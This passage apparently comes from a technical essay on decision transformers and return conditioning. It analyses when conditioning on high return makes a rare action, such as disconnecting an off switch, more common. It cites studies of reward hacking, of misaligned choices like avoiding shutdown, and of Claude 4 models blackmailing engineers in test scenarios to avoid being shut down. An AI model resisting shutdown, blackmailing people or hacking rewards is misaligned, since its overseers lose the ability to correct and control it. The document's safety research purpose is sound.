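| Disconnecting the button or leaving it connected | 1.01 | 999 to 1 | Rarity |
| Action C or action A in the first section | 2.25 | 24.5 to 1 | Rarity |
| Brandfonbrener's rare good action or the common one | 99 | 99 to 1 | Rarity, exactly balanced by the evidence |
| Sure 0.99 or a gamble, target 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | Luck |
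| Sure point or a gamble, target 10 | 0 | 1 to 999 | Luck |
| Special arm or the other 99, threshold 0.99 | 0.24 | 99 to 1 | Luck and rarity |

In this test, "luck" includes differences in how the recorded players continued after an action. An action with a higher average return may still reach a high target less often because a few players followed the alternative with exceptional play.

The test also shows that Paster and colleagues' slot machine is a milder case than the gamble for 10 points. With the payouts assumed above, the likelihood ratio is 2 in favour of the sure action, but the agent still plays the machine because the recorded players often did. If they had played it a hundredth as often as they took the sure action, the agent would play it about once in 200 games. The same change in the data would not help a user who asks for 10 points in the other game, because an exact predictor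 will gamble every time as long as a single recorded gambler has won. Only a different target or conditioning variable will stop it.

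## Datasets that mix ordinary and expert players

In most examples so far, all the recorded players behaved alike, so a rare action was not evidence of a player's skill. Real recordings often mix good and bad players. Return-conditioned models can learn from both, as Kumar and colleagues pointed out. But in a mixed dataset, conditioning on high return can make a rare action common even if the action has no effect.

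### A bell that only experts ring

Suppose players can ring a bell on the first turn of a game, and ringing it has no effect on the rest of the game. Experts play 1% of the recorded episodes. They always ring the bell, out of superstition, and reach the target score in 50% of their episodes. Ordinary players never ring it and reach the target in 0.5% of theirs.

In 100,000 episodes, ordinary players succeed in 495 of their 99,000 and experts succeed in 500 of their 1,000. The bell therefore rings in 500 of the 995 successful episodes. An exact predictor conditioned on reaching the target rings it with probability 50.3%, compared with 1% without conditioning.

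The likelihood ratio in favour of ringing is 100, just above the 99 to 1 odds against it. $P(G \mid s, a)$ is a frequency in the recordings, and it is high for ringing because the people who ring are good at the game. Bayes' rule gives the same result whether an action causes success or successful players just happen to share it. The calculation would be the same even if the bell distracted the experts and they would have succeeded 55% of the time without it.

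The same could happen in the shutdown game. If only the experts disconnected the off switch, a model asked for a score that few ordinary players reach would disconnect it about half the time, even though this removes only a 1% risk.

The effect of conditioning depends on which players rang the bell, as well as how often it was rung overall. If experts and ordinary players each rang it in 1% of their episodes, conditioning would leave its probability at 1%. If only ordinary players rang it, in 1,000 of their episodes, about 5 of the 995 successes would include it, and its probability would fall to 0.5%. The bell rings in 1,000 of the 100,000 episodes in all three datasets, but the share of successful episodes that include it varies a hundredfold.

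That share also depends on the target. In the table, experts always ring the bell and still play 1% of episodes.

| Target score | Ordinary players who reach it | Experts who reach it | Probability of ringing after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 90% | 4.3% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 50% | 50.3% |
| High | 0.01% | 20% | 95.3% |

Raising the target return made no difference in the original shutdown game, because good and bad players disconnected the button equally often. When the dataset mixes ordinary and expert players, a higher target leads the model to imitate the experts, including their habits.

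How often an exact predictor takes an action in a given situation depends only on the training episodes that reached that situation. Suppose only experts reach level five, and all of them ring a second bell there. Fewer than 1% of all episodes include that bell, but an exact predictor that reaches it will always ring it, whether the user asks for a high return or a low one.

Russo notes that when the recordings come from several kinds of player, his results apply only if the situation includes the full history of the episode. Earlier moves show which kind of player is acting. Given that history, an exact predictor that has rung the bell goes on to play like an expert, because its own ringing raises the probability it assigns to the player being an expert. A predictor given only the current position blends expert and ordinary play at every move.

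### Players who saw a hidden card

Copying a useless action, such as ringing a bell that has no effect, doesn't reduce reward. But copying can reduce reward substantially when the recorded players chose an action using information that is missing from the model's input.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trained on the expert's choices but not given the prize's location opens each box half the time, so it gets the frog in half of its attempts. Conditioning on winning the prize does not help, because every recorded episode ended with the prize.

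Ortega and colleagues argue that conditioning on a goal or a return fails in general when a hidden fact influenced both the expert's choice and the outcome. The model infers the hidden fact from the request, which gives it false information. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives an example of this kind of inference. If we learn that someone will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we can conclude that the treasure was already there yesterday. The inference is sound for an observer who learns of the find, but a user's request for treasure is not evidence that any is buried there.

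A card game shows how this can make a rare action more common and the results worse. Suppose a hidden card makes a bold bid certain to win in 10% of games and certain to lose in the rest, while a cautious bid wins 20% of the time whatever the card. The recorded players could see the card, and they bid boldly whenever a bold bid would win and cautiously otherwise.

In 1,000 recorded games, the players won all 100 of their bold bids and 180 of their 900 cautious bids. Conditioning on a win raises the probability of a bold bid from 10% to 100/280, or about 36%. But a model that can't see the card wins only 10% of its bold bids.

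| Strategy without seeing the card | Bold bids | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Always bid cautiously | 0% | 20.0% |
| Copy the recorded players | 10% | 19.0% |
| Condition on winning | 36% | 16.4% |

The likelihood ratio in favour of a bold bid is 5 in the recordings, but bidding boldly without seeing the card halves the chance of winning. Russo's guarantee that conditioning never lowers the success rate does not apply here, because it assumes the players' choices depended only on what the model sees.

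Extra information can also make an imitator perform worse, and a test of predictive accuracy may not reveal the problem. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) describes experiments that added nuisance variables to an imitator's input. In the video game Pong, the imitator with these variables predicted unseen demonstrations better than the one without them, but earned less reward when it played.

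### One game with several datasets

Suppose the game with the useless bell also has the button from the first section, which has a 1% chance of destroying whoever slaps it. In the next table, the game stays the same and only the recordings change. When the recordings include experts, the experts play 1% of episodes and succeed 100 times as often as ordinary players, counting any losses to the button.

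| Action | Who takes it in the recordings | Before conditioning | After conditioning | Reward maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring the bell | 1% of players at every skill level | 1% | 1% | No preference |
| Ring the bell | All experts, no ordinary players | 1% | 50.3% | No preference |
| Press the button | 99% of players at every skill level | 99% | 98.99% | Never |
| Leave the button alone | 1% of players at every skill level | 1% | 1.01% | Always |
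| Press the button | All experts, no ordinary players | 1% | 50.3% | Never |
| Leave the button alone | All experts, no ordinary players | 1% | 50.3% | Always |
| Leave the button alone | Nobody | 0% | 0% | Always |
| Leave the button alone | An agent trained to maximise reward, in 99.9% of episodes | 99.9% | 99.901% | Always |

The third and fourth rows describe the same recordings, since pressing the button is a common harmful habit and leaving it alone is a rare protective action. Conditioning on high return barely changes how often either happens, because the button so rarely destroys anyone.

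In the fifth row, conditioning makes a rare harmful action common. The experts win often despite the harm, so a model that copies successful players also copies their mistake. In the sixth row, conditioning makes a helpful action more common in the same way. The likelihood ratio is 100 in both rows, so a developer can't tell from the return alone whether the action helps or harms. They would have to compare experts who pressed the button with experts who didn't, but each set of recordings contains only one of these groups.

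If experts leave the button alone, raising their share of the data from 1% to 8.3% raises the conditioned probability of leaving it alone from about 50% to 90%. Each expert episode is 100 times as likely to succeed as an ordinary one, so it carries 100 times as much weight.

If no player in the dataset leaves the button alone, no target return can help an exact predictor, and any change in behaviour depends on how a network generalizes to unseen actions. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a practical case of missing data. The researchers trained agents on recordings of a skilled program playing Atari games, with part of the screen masked. In most games other than Boxing, these agents did significantly better than agents trained on a weaker program. In Boxing, the researchers masked the right half of the screen, where the skilled program tended to fight. The recordings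 contained no useful behaviour in the visible half, and none of the tested algorithms could learn the game.

In the last row, a reward-maximising agent already takes the protective action often, and conditioning keeps it common. If the agent had also learned to exploit a loophole in the reward, conditioning would preserve that behaviour too.

### Can developers trust human recordings?

The safety of a conditioned model therefore depends heavily on the people who produced its data. In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks argues that recordings of humans reflect values that the reward leaves out. People don't knock over vases because they know nobody likes broken ones, so a model trained on their episodes is unlikely to knock them over either, even if the reward ignores vases. He expects such a model to be unlikely to engage in reward hacking, which means earning a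 high score through a loophole, for the same reason.

Marks presents this as a suggestive sketch that is worth testing with experiments. He applies it to tasks where people can demonstrate a safe baseline, such as tending a kitchen or writing economics papers, and is less confident about tasks such as managing a smart power grid.

His vase argument assumes that nobody in the recordings breaks one. Suppose instead that 1% of cleaners take a shortcut that always breaks a vase, and that they finish in record time in 50% of episodes, compared with 0.5% for everyone else. These are the same numbers as in the bell example, so a model conditioned on a record time will break the vase about half the time. Conditioning on high return preserves an unstated norm only if the most successful people also followed it.

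A commenter on the post raised a different problem, which is that if people keep well away from vases, the recordings contain few examples of what to do next to one, and a model that drifts too close may behave erratically. Marks agreed that unfamiliar situations remain an issue. He had noted in the post that DALL-E 2, an image generator, still produced normal-looking pictures from gibberish prompts, but he considered this weak evidence that such models stay predictable.

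Internet text is harder to trust than recordings of careful cleaners. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers asking a language model what a good person would do to accomplish a task. The model may instead imitate someone who only thinks they are good. Selecting harder for impressive answers adds the risk that the best one comes from the model imitating a deceptive AI that is pretending to be a brilliant biologist. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also warns that a model might predict the output of malign AI systems, and recommends choosing conditions under which humans would have written the text.

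A commenter replying to *Quantilizers and Generative Models* expected the statistical trade-off between filtering and safety to be fairly unimportant, and thought the larger problem was that the training distribution is unsafe. Selecting for success may not fix this, because it doesn't filter out behaviour unrelated to success, such as ringing the bell that players of every skill ring equally often. If 10% of a model's answers are harmful and score as well as the rest, 10% of the selected answers will be harmful however strict the selection. Selection removes harmful answers only if they score lower than the others, and it increases their share if they score higher.

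These positions conflict less than they seem to because they concern different data. Marks's argument is plausible for a narrow task that careful people have demonstrated many times, but it is much less reassuring for a model trained on everything people have written, including fiction about machines that kill people.

### Text about AI in the training data

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that online speculation about AI being hard to control could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. A language model might learn from it that powerful AI systems tend to misbehave, and then misbehave itself when it plays the part of an AI system. The paper cites an experiment in which training on documents about reward hacking induced reward hacking. It suggests filtering out such text, though this might somewhat reduce the model's general capabilities.

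Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters on different versions of the same data. One version left out most discussion of AI. Two others kept it and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations. The researchers gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. They had based the synthetic documents on some of these scenarios and held back the rest.

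| Training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, and the improvement carried over to the held-back scenarios. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Their effect did not carry over, and a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time, so a rate of 45% or 51% may reflect near-random choice more than a harmful tendency.

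Further training to make the models helpful and safe did not erase the benefit. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after this stage. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. How often a behaviour appears in the original text therefore doesn't reliably predict how often it appears in the finished model.

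Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report related evidence from Anthropic's own models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers attribute this largely to gaps in safety training, so the models relied on expectations from pretraining about how an AI would behave in such a story. They think those expectations most likely came from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

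One of their experiments closely resembles conditioning on success. They generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar temptations, kept only those in which the assistant resisted, and trained the model to imitate them. Misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. A model that predicted those transcripts exactly would never give in to the temptations they contain, so the remaining failures come from imperfect learning or from how the network generalised to the test scenarios. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%, although the assistant resisted in both sets.

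Kutasov and colleagues also tried changing the model's expectations directly by training it on stories about admirable AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The result fits their explanation, but it doesn't establish that science fiction caused the original behaviour, since new stories might also override a tendency that came from somewhere else.

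## Trained decision transformers asked for very high returns

The formula for conditioning on success is undefined if no recorded episode earned the requested return. Training adjusts the network only on returns that occurred, so it does not determine how the network acts when asked for a return that never did. For example, if no recorded player scored more than 5,000 points, two networks can predict every recorded action equally well and still act differently when the user asks for 6,000.

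How a decision transformer acts when asked for a very high return depends on how the network generalises from lower returns. The network uses the same weights for every target, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that a small, well-structured model can learn from low-return episodes how to act for a high return.

### Two predictions for an unseen score

In the comments under *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible*, one commenter expected a model asked for a very high return in the shutdown game to disconnect the button, if the recordings show clearly enough how shutdown works. Raymond D thought it more likely that the model would keep to familiar actions.

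In the original game, the trend in the data favours the second prediction. The correct probability of disconnecting is about 0.101% whether the target is 1,000 points or 5,000. A network that extends this flat trend to 6,000 will still disconnect in about one game in a thousand. To disconnect more often, it must have learned that shutdown ends the scoring and that disconnecting prevents shutdown, and it must apply that knowledge to a target absent from its training data.

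The trend looks different if only expert players disconnect. In the bell example from the previous section, the probability of ringing rose from 4.3% to 50.3% to 95.3% as the target rose. A network that extends a similar trend will disconnect almost every time, even if it hasn't learned what the button does. So a model disconnecting at 6,000 points would not be enough to confirm the commenter's prediction.

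Both predictions assume that the target affects the model's actions at all, and in many trained models it barely does.

### Models that ignore the target

*Decision Transformer* (2021) reported that its models' average returns reasonably matched the returns requested. But when Tanaka, Abe and colleagues trained a decision transformer on recordings of a simulated four-legged robot for *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024), it overshot every target they tried by a wide margin. The network's first attention layer, which controls how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of processing, gave nearly all the weight to the robot's situation and very little to the return.

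Their redesigned network processes returns separately, so that the target return has to influence the action. They report that this reduced the average gap between requested and achieved return by 54.9% on simulated robots and 34.4% on Atari games.

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, compared six models on nine sets of robot recordings from D4RL, a standard benchmark. They requested returns across the benchmark's whole range and measured the root-mean-square error between requested and achieved scores. Scores run from about 0 for random behaviour to about 100 for an expert. The table shows four of the models. QT and Q-ALIGN DT (Yang and Zhang's own model) also use a critic, a network that estimates the average return after each action.

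| Model | HalfCheetah, medium-quality data | Walker2d, medium-quality data | Mean over nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 29.2 | 30.7 | 21.4 |
| Return-aligned decision transformer | 25.2 | 18.7 | 18.6 |
| QT | 28.1 | 38.3 | 34.2 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 12.4 | 6.3 | 9.0 |

If the targets are spread evenly from 0 to 100, an agent that ignores them and always scores 50 has an error of 28.9, about the same as the decision transformer's 29.2 on HalfCheetah. An agent that always scores 100 has an error of 57.7. QT came close to this pattern on one Walker2d dataset, where it earned high returns regardless of the target and had an error of 63.7.

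The return-aligned network's advantage was also smaller here than in Tanaka and colleagues' own tests. Its mean error was 13% lower than the decision transformer's, but on another HalfCheetah dataset its error was higher, at 50.2 compared with 30.9. The two teams used different error measures, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

In *Double Check My Desired Return*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) saw the same lack of response in EpiCare, a simulation of medical treatment. Raising the target from 40% to 80% of the highest recorded return hardly changed the decision transformer's results.

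A model can ignore the target return even when training has succeeded. If one agent produced all the recordings and its returns varied mostly by chance, an exact predictor would barely respond to the target. In other cases, the network has failed to learn a relationship that the data contain. Either way, a model that ignores the target just imitates the recorded agents, so it takes a rare action about as often as they did.

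### Targets above the recordings

*Decision Transformer* included experiments with target returns higher than any in the dataset. For the Atari games Qbert and Seaquest, the target was about five times the highest return in the dataset, while for Breakout and Pong it was about equal to the highest. According to *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, the original paper noted that asking for higher returns could lead a model to exceed every recorded return on some tasks, but only up to a point.

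Pei and colleagues tested such requests more systematically. They removed the highest-scoring episodes from recordings of two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d, then trained models on the rest and set targets both below and above the new maximum. The decision transformer matched the target only where the recordings had many similar returns, and it did not reliably reach the higher targets. Their own model, Doctor, stayed much closer to the target, even some way above the maximum.

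Doctor was less accurate at low targets in a separate maze task, in which an agent earns more by staying near a goal. Targets of 10, 40 and 80 produced returns of 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2, so returns rose with the target but far exceeded the lowest one.

A model can exceed the highest recorded return without making a rare action common. A HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the robot can raise its return by running slightly faster at each one. Yang and Zhang found that higher targets made Q-ALIGN DT's robot run faster. By contrast, no series of small adjustments to ordinary play leads to disconnecting a button.

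### How many recordings a rare success needs

A developer may never collect enough recordings to capture the right answer, even when the recordings could in principle contain it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show this with an environment with no randomness. An agent first chooses between two openings, and the recorded agents chose each half the time. After the good opening, one move earns 1 point and the agent can repeat it, but the recorded agents made that move only 10% of the time. After the bad opening, the corresponding move earns half a point, and they made it 50% of the time.

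To score $k$ points after the good opening, an agent needs $k$ rewarding moves in a row, which happens with probability $0.1^k$. After the bad opening it needs $2k$ moves in a row, which happens with probability $0.5^{2k}$, or $0.25^k$. The likelihood ratio of the good opening to the bad is therefore $0.4^k$, which falls as the target rises. But an episode of $H$ steps allows at most $H/2$ points after the bad opening, so any higher return must come from the good one. The table applies these frequencies to episodes of 20 steps.

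| Target return | Probability of the good opening after conditioning | Recorded episodes with this return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 1 in 6 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 9 | 0.03% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 11 | 100% | 1 in 200 billion |

An exact predictor asked for 11 points always chooses the good opening, but a developer would need hundreds of billions of recordings to see one 11-point episode. That number grows roughly as $10^{H/2}$. With fewer recordings, the network has to extrapolate from lower returns. As the requested return rises from 1 to 9, the good opening becomes less likely, and a network that continued this trend would almost never choose it at 11.

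A method that learns the value of each move separately avoids this problem. The one-point move appears in about 1 in 20 recorded episodes, so a few hundred episodes are enough to learn what it earns, and the method can then calculate the return from repeating it.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give a general upper limit on the loss from finite data. The limit is proportional to $1/\alpha$. In each situation, some share of the episodes that pass through it earned the target return, and $\alpha$ is the smallest of these shares. The part of the limit due to limited data shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of recordings, so if the target return becomes ten times rarer, keeping the same guarantee takes 10,000 times as many recordings. This is a worst-case limit, and a network that generalises well may need far fewer.

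The researchers tested the problem with networks in a simple navigation task. The agent in the recorded data wandered at random, drifting towards one corner. A region in the centre gave a reward of 1 per step, and a "ring of fire" around it gave −1. Because the ring was larger than the goal, most walks that reached the goal lost more in the ring than they gained. Return-conditioned models failed to achieve positive returns. When the researchers replaced the ring with a reward that rose gradually towards the goal, the same kinds of model performed well.

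Giving rare high-return episodes more weight in training can help. In *Rebalancing Return Coverage for Conditional Sequence Modeling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 2025), Bai, Chen and colleagues derive a bound that depends on how well the recordings cover both expert returns and the other returns a model may meet while running. They add a penalty in training for departing from an expert policy. For one common type of network output, they prove that this is equivalent to counting each expert episode $1 + w$ times, where $w$ is the weight of the penalty.

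Rebalancing the training data toward expert episodes can change the behaviour distribution, depending on which episodes count as expert. If every episode with a return of 90 gets the same extra weight, that weight cancels when an exact predictor conditions on 90, and the rare action stays as rare as before. The network only trains more on those episodes. If only some episodes with that return get extra weight, their actions become more common in the prior. On three simulated robots, rebalancing alone raised the decision transformer's average score from 100.6 to 104.0, and adding a critic raised it to 109.1.

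### Adding a critic

A critic learns from individual steps by adding the reward for an action to the estimated value of what follows, so it can combine the good parts of different episodes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return conditioning cannot do this in general, even with unlimited data. Critic-guided methods differ in how much an action's frequency in the training data still influences which action they choose.

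Some of the early methods that Yang and Zhang describe use a critic to relabel the recorded returns. In the first section's example, actions A, B and C succeed at rates of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.90, and the recorded agents chose C only 2% of the time. Suppose the developer replaces each episode's return of 0 or 1 with the average reward of the action taken. If the user then asks for 0.90, only episodes with C match, so an exact predictor always chooses C. If the user asks for at least 0.40, episodes with A also match, and the predictor chooses C only 3.9% of the time. Relabelling therefore overcomes C's rarity here only if the requested return excludes the other actions.

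Doctor leaves the recorded returns unchanged and uses the critic when the model runs. It samples many returns close to the target, generates an action for each with the network, and carries out the action whose estimated value is nearest the target. If the target is higher than any achievable return, Doctor chooses the candidate with the highest estimated value. Frequency still matters, because Doctor can choose the rare action only if the network generates it. If each of 300 candidates had an independent 0.1% chance of being that action, it would appear among them about 26% of the time.

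QT adds the critic to training. Its loss is the squared distance between the model's action and the recorded one, minus a multiple of the critic's estimate. Suppose a car can go straight (0) or swerve (1), and 0.1% of recorded drivers swerved. The average squared distance is 0.999 for swerving and 0.001 for going straight, so the critic's term must be at least 0.998 higher for swerving. If 1% of drivers had swerved, the required difference would be 0.98. Making swerving ten times rarer barely increases the required difference, whereas exact conditioning would need a likelihood ratio about ten times as high.

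Q-ALIGN DT uses the critic to train the model to choose better actions when given higher targets. During training, it shifts the target up or down, compares the critic's estimates for the two resulting actions, and adds a penalty if the higher target produced the action with the lower estimate. It also trains the critic on actions the model would take with a raised target, so that the critic's estimates reflect better play than the recorded agents usually managed.

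For targets above every recorded return, Yang and Zhang prove that an idealised version of this method chooses the action with the highest estimated value among those in the data, however rare it is. The imitation term disappears because no recorded episode has such a return. What remains is a ranking loss, equal to the total frequency of all recorded actions that the critic rates above the chosen one. If the critic is accurate in the three-action example, the losses are:

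| Chosen action | Recorded actions with a higher value | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | 0.02 |
| B | A and C | 0.51 |
| C | None | 0 |

The proof shows that a critic can remove the behaviour distribution's influence if training is perfect, because only C brings the loss to zero. But rarity may still matter when training is imperfect. Choosing A leaves a loss of just 0.02, and would leave 0.001 if one recorded agent in a thousand had chosen C, so a real network that stops slightly short of the minimum could settle on A. The critic would also have few examples from which to learn C's value.

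### Testing whether a rare action stays rare

The *Dichotomy of Control* experiment described earlier comes closest to a direct test, and in it return conditioning did not favour the better action. But that action made up at least 10% of the recorded choices, far more than one in a thousand, and the experiment did not involve returns higher than those in the data. The useful behaviour was much rarer in the ring-of-fire task, but the models may have failed there because they had almost no successful episodes to learn from.

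In 2022, Marks proposed several tests of whether models trained on human recordings avoid harmful shortcuts. One test uses gridworlds, small environments made of squares. In one gridworld, an agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can also earn reward by putting a bucket on its head. The human recordings would show only proper watering. The experimenter would first check that the trained model also waters properly, then let it keep learning from its own episodes and record when the bucket trick appears and how quickly it spreads.

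Marks also suggested checking whether a model finds a known exploit in Qbert that gives unlimited points, and repeating an experiment in which a summarising model overfitted to a fixed reward model. He wanted to compare the results with those of other reinforcement learning agents, including ones trained with a KL penalty. None of the experiments described above includes these tests.

A modified version of the locked-door game could distinguish the two predictions. Suppose richer rewards are behind the door, and one player in a thousand opens it at every skill level. The experimenter deletes every episode that scored above 10,000 points but keeps those in which players opened the door, collected a few of the richer rewards and then lost early. Among the remaining episodes, players who opened the door should score about as well as those who didn't, so the trend in the data is flat.

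The experimenter trains a decision transformer and checks that its scores rise as the target goes from 2,000 to 8,000. A model that fails this check can't be used to test how requests for high returns affect rare actions. The experimenter then sets the target to 12,000 points, which a player can reach only through the door. If the probability of opening the door stays near 0.1%, the model has kept to familiar actions. The model may have inferred that reaching the target requires opening the door if that probability rises towards 100%.

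To rule out erratic extrapolation, the experimenter would train a second model on a version with nothing useful behind the door. If that model also opens the door when asked for 12,000, the first result is not evidence of inference. Repeating the test with door-opening rates from 0.01% to 10%, and with a critic added, would show how strongly the original rate limits how often the model opens the door.

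Reading the probability of opening the door directly from the network would be better than counting openings, since a rate of 0.1% produces only about ten openings in 10,000 games. The experimenter could also examine how the network computes that probability. *Decision Transformer Interpretability* analysed a one-layer decision transformer in a gridworld in this way and found behaviours that depended on particular combinations of target return and observation.

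## Retraining a model on its own successful episodes

In the previous sections, the recordings stay fixed, so a rare action starts from the same low probability every time a user conditions the model. If the developer instead retrains the model on its own successful episodes, each round starts from the probabilities the last round produced, and even a small advantage can build up until the action is common. A commenter on the shutdown game predicted that disconnecting the off switch would become common in this way.

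### How each round changes the odds

Suppose a model chooses once per episode, and each episode succeeds or fails. In each round the developer collects new episodes from the model, keeps the successful ones and trains the model to imitate them. Let $\pi_k(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ after $k$ rounds and $p_a$ its success rate. By Bayes' rule, each round multiplies the action's probability by $p_a$ and rescales. Douglas and colleagues show by induction that after $k$ rounds

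$$\pi_k(a) \propto \beta(a)\,p_a^{\,k} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\pi_k(a)}{\pi_k(b)} = \frac{\beta(a)}{\beta(b)} \times \left(\frac{p_a}{p_b}\right)^k$$

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of $a$ against $b$ by the likelihood ratio. The table shows how many rounds a rare action needs to reach a probability of about 50%.

| Likelihood ratio | Starting at 1 in 1,000 | Starting at 1 in a million |
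|---|---|---|
| 1/0.99 (the shutdown game) | 688 | 1,375 |
| 1.1 | 73 | 145 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 100 | 2 | 3 |

Making the action a thousand times rarer at the start only about doubles the number of rounds needed for it to become common. An action with a ratio above 1 therefore takes longer to become common if it starts out rarer, but it no longer stays rare. As with the earlier KL penalties, retraining for $n$ rounds amounts to conditioning on $n$ successes in a row.

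This assumes unlimited episodes. With a limited number, a rare action can disappear by chance, and later rounds cannot restore it. Suppose each round collects 10,000 games and the model exactly copies the frequencies in the successful ones. About ten games in the first round include a disconnection. If the ratio is 1/0.99, the standard formula for the spread of a slightly favourable gene gives disconnecting only about an 18% chance of taking over. If the ratio is 2, the chance that disconnecting dies out is below 0.1%. Russo raises the same concern more generally, arguing that nothing forces the model to explore, so progress could stall.

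### The online decision transformer

*Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) turns retraining into a practical algorithm. The algorithm first trains a decision transformer on recorded episodes, then fills a buffer with the ones that earned the highest returns. In each round it runs one new episode, replaces the oldest episode in the buffer with it, and updates the network 300 times on samples from the buffer. For most of the simulated robots in the paper, the buffer holds 1,000 episodes, so none of the original recordings remain in it after 1,000 rounds.

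The algorithm labels each new episode with the return it earned instead of the return the user requested, so it keeps failed episodes as well as successful ones and selects between them by conditioning on a high return. Without the relabelling, performance on the Hopper robot soon stopped improving. The algorithm also keeps the average randomness of the actions above a minimum, so the model keeps trying variations.

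After 200,000 steps of new experience, the Hopper score on medium-quality data rose from 67.0 to 97.5. The average gain over eight robot datasets was about 6 points, and HalfCheetah hardly changed. HalfCheetah's episodes are long, so the program had replaced only about 200 of the 1,000 episodes in its buffer. This may partly explain the small change, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

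Retraining also changed how the model responded to the target return. Before retraining, Hopper's return rose with the target up to a target of about 0.85 on the researchers' scale. Afterwards, it stopped rising once the target reached about 0.1. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model had concentrated on a single policy. If so, a user can't recover the old behaviour by asking for a lower return, because the behaviour distribution has changed.

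### Acting as if someone else will finish the episode

So far the likelihood ratio has stayed the same in every round. It can change in an episode with several actions, because retraining improves the model's later actions. Retraining therefore corrects predictor-policy incoherence, in which a model chooses its first action as if a weaker player would take the later ones.

In the earlier three-card game, conditioning favours starting with a heart, which succeeds half the time, over starting with a diamond, which always succeeds if the player then chooses two more diamonds. The table shows the effect of retraining with exact predictors.

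| Rounds | Probability of starting with a diamond | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (recorded players) | 50% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 33% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 67% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 80% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 99.8% |

In the first round, the likelihood ratio for a diamond is one half. After that round, the model always completes a sequence that starts with a diamond, so the ratio rises to 2 and the odds of a diamond double in each later round.

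Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated exact conditioning converges to an optimal policy in any finite game with a success-or-failure reward, if the original policy gives every action some probability in every situation. A multi-step way of disconnecting a button could therefore become common even if conditioning made it rarer at first.

According to the proof, equally good actions also keep their original proportions. That is true for a single choice but not for longer games, where an optimal action can stay uncommon because the recorded players played badly after it. If starting with a heart always succeeded too, the first round would lower the probability of starting with a diamond from 50% to 20%. Both openings would then always succeed, so later rounds would leave it at 20%.

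The researchers tested retraining with a small decision transformer that had learned from all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They asked it to win against an opponent that moved at random, and scored a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. They then trained it on 10,000 of its own games and repeated the process.

| Model asked to win | Score when moving first | Score when moving second |
|---|---|---|
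| Before retraining | 0.713 | 0.615 |
| After one round | 0.823 | 0.678 |
| After two rounds | 0.833 | 0.683 |

The model moved first in every game used for retraining, yet it also improved when moving second. Most of the gain came in the first round. The experiment is weaker evidence for the proposed cause, because measured incoherence did not fall steadily. For the first player, it fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. The researchers' theorem guarantees only that incoherence vanishes in the limit.

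### Treating a guess as knowledge

The other failure that Douglas and colleagues study is auto-suggestive delusion, in which a model treats its own action as evidence of something it never observed. In Ortega and colleagues' example of the prize and the frog, the model picks a box at random. Because every recorded choice was correct, it then predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, when it should predict 50%.

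A language model can make the same mistake with text. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model has no information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". It then writes as if Maxwell were the author, since people who name an author usually know who it is.

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the model's actions as interventions, which can affect what happens next but are not evidence about hidden facts that were already settled. This requires knowing which variables cause which. They add that the delusion does not arise if no hidden factor influences both actions and observations, and that many practical domains may be little affected.

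Retraining offers another remedy because the model's own episodes include its wrong guesses. In the earlier game with a hidden card, conditioning on a win raised the rate of bold bids from 10% to 36%. Without seeing the card, the model wins half as often with a bold bid as with a cautious one, so the likelihood ratio is one half in its own games, compared with 5 in the old recordings. If the developer discards those recordings, retraining lowers the rate of bold bids to 22% after the second round, 12% after the third and 3% after the fifth.

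Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock of 15 switches. Ten positions of the code stayed the same in every game and five changed at random. The recorded experts knew the whole code and opened the lock without trial and error, so a model trained on their games would predict success once it had flipped the last switches, whether or not the code was right. Retraining the model on its own attempts reduced the researchers' measure of this overconfidence from 1.39 to 0.18, but the share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

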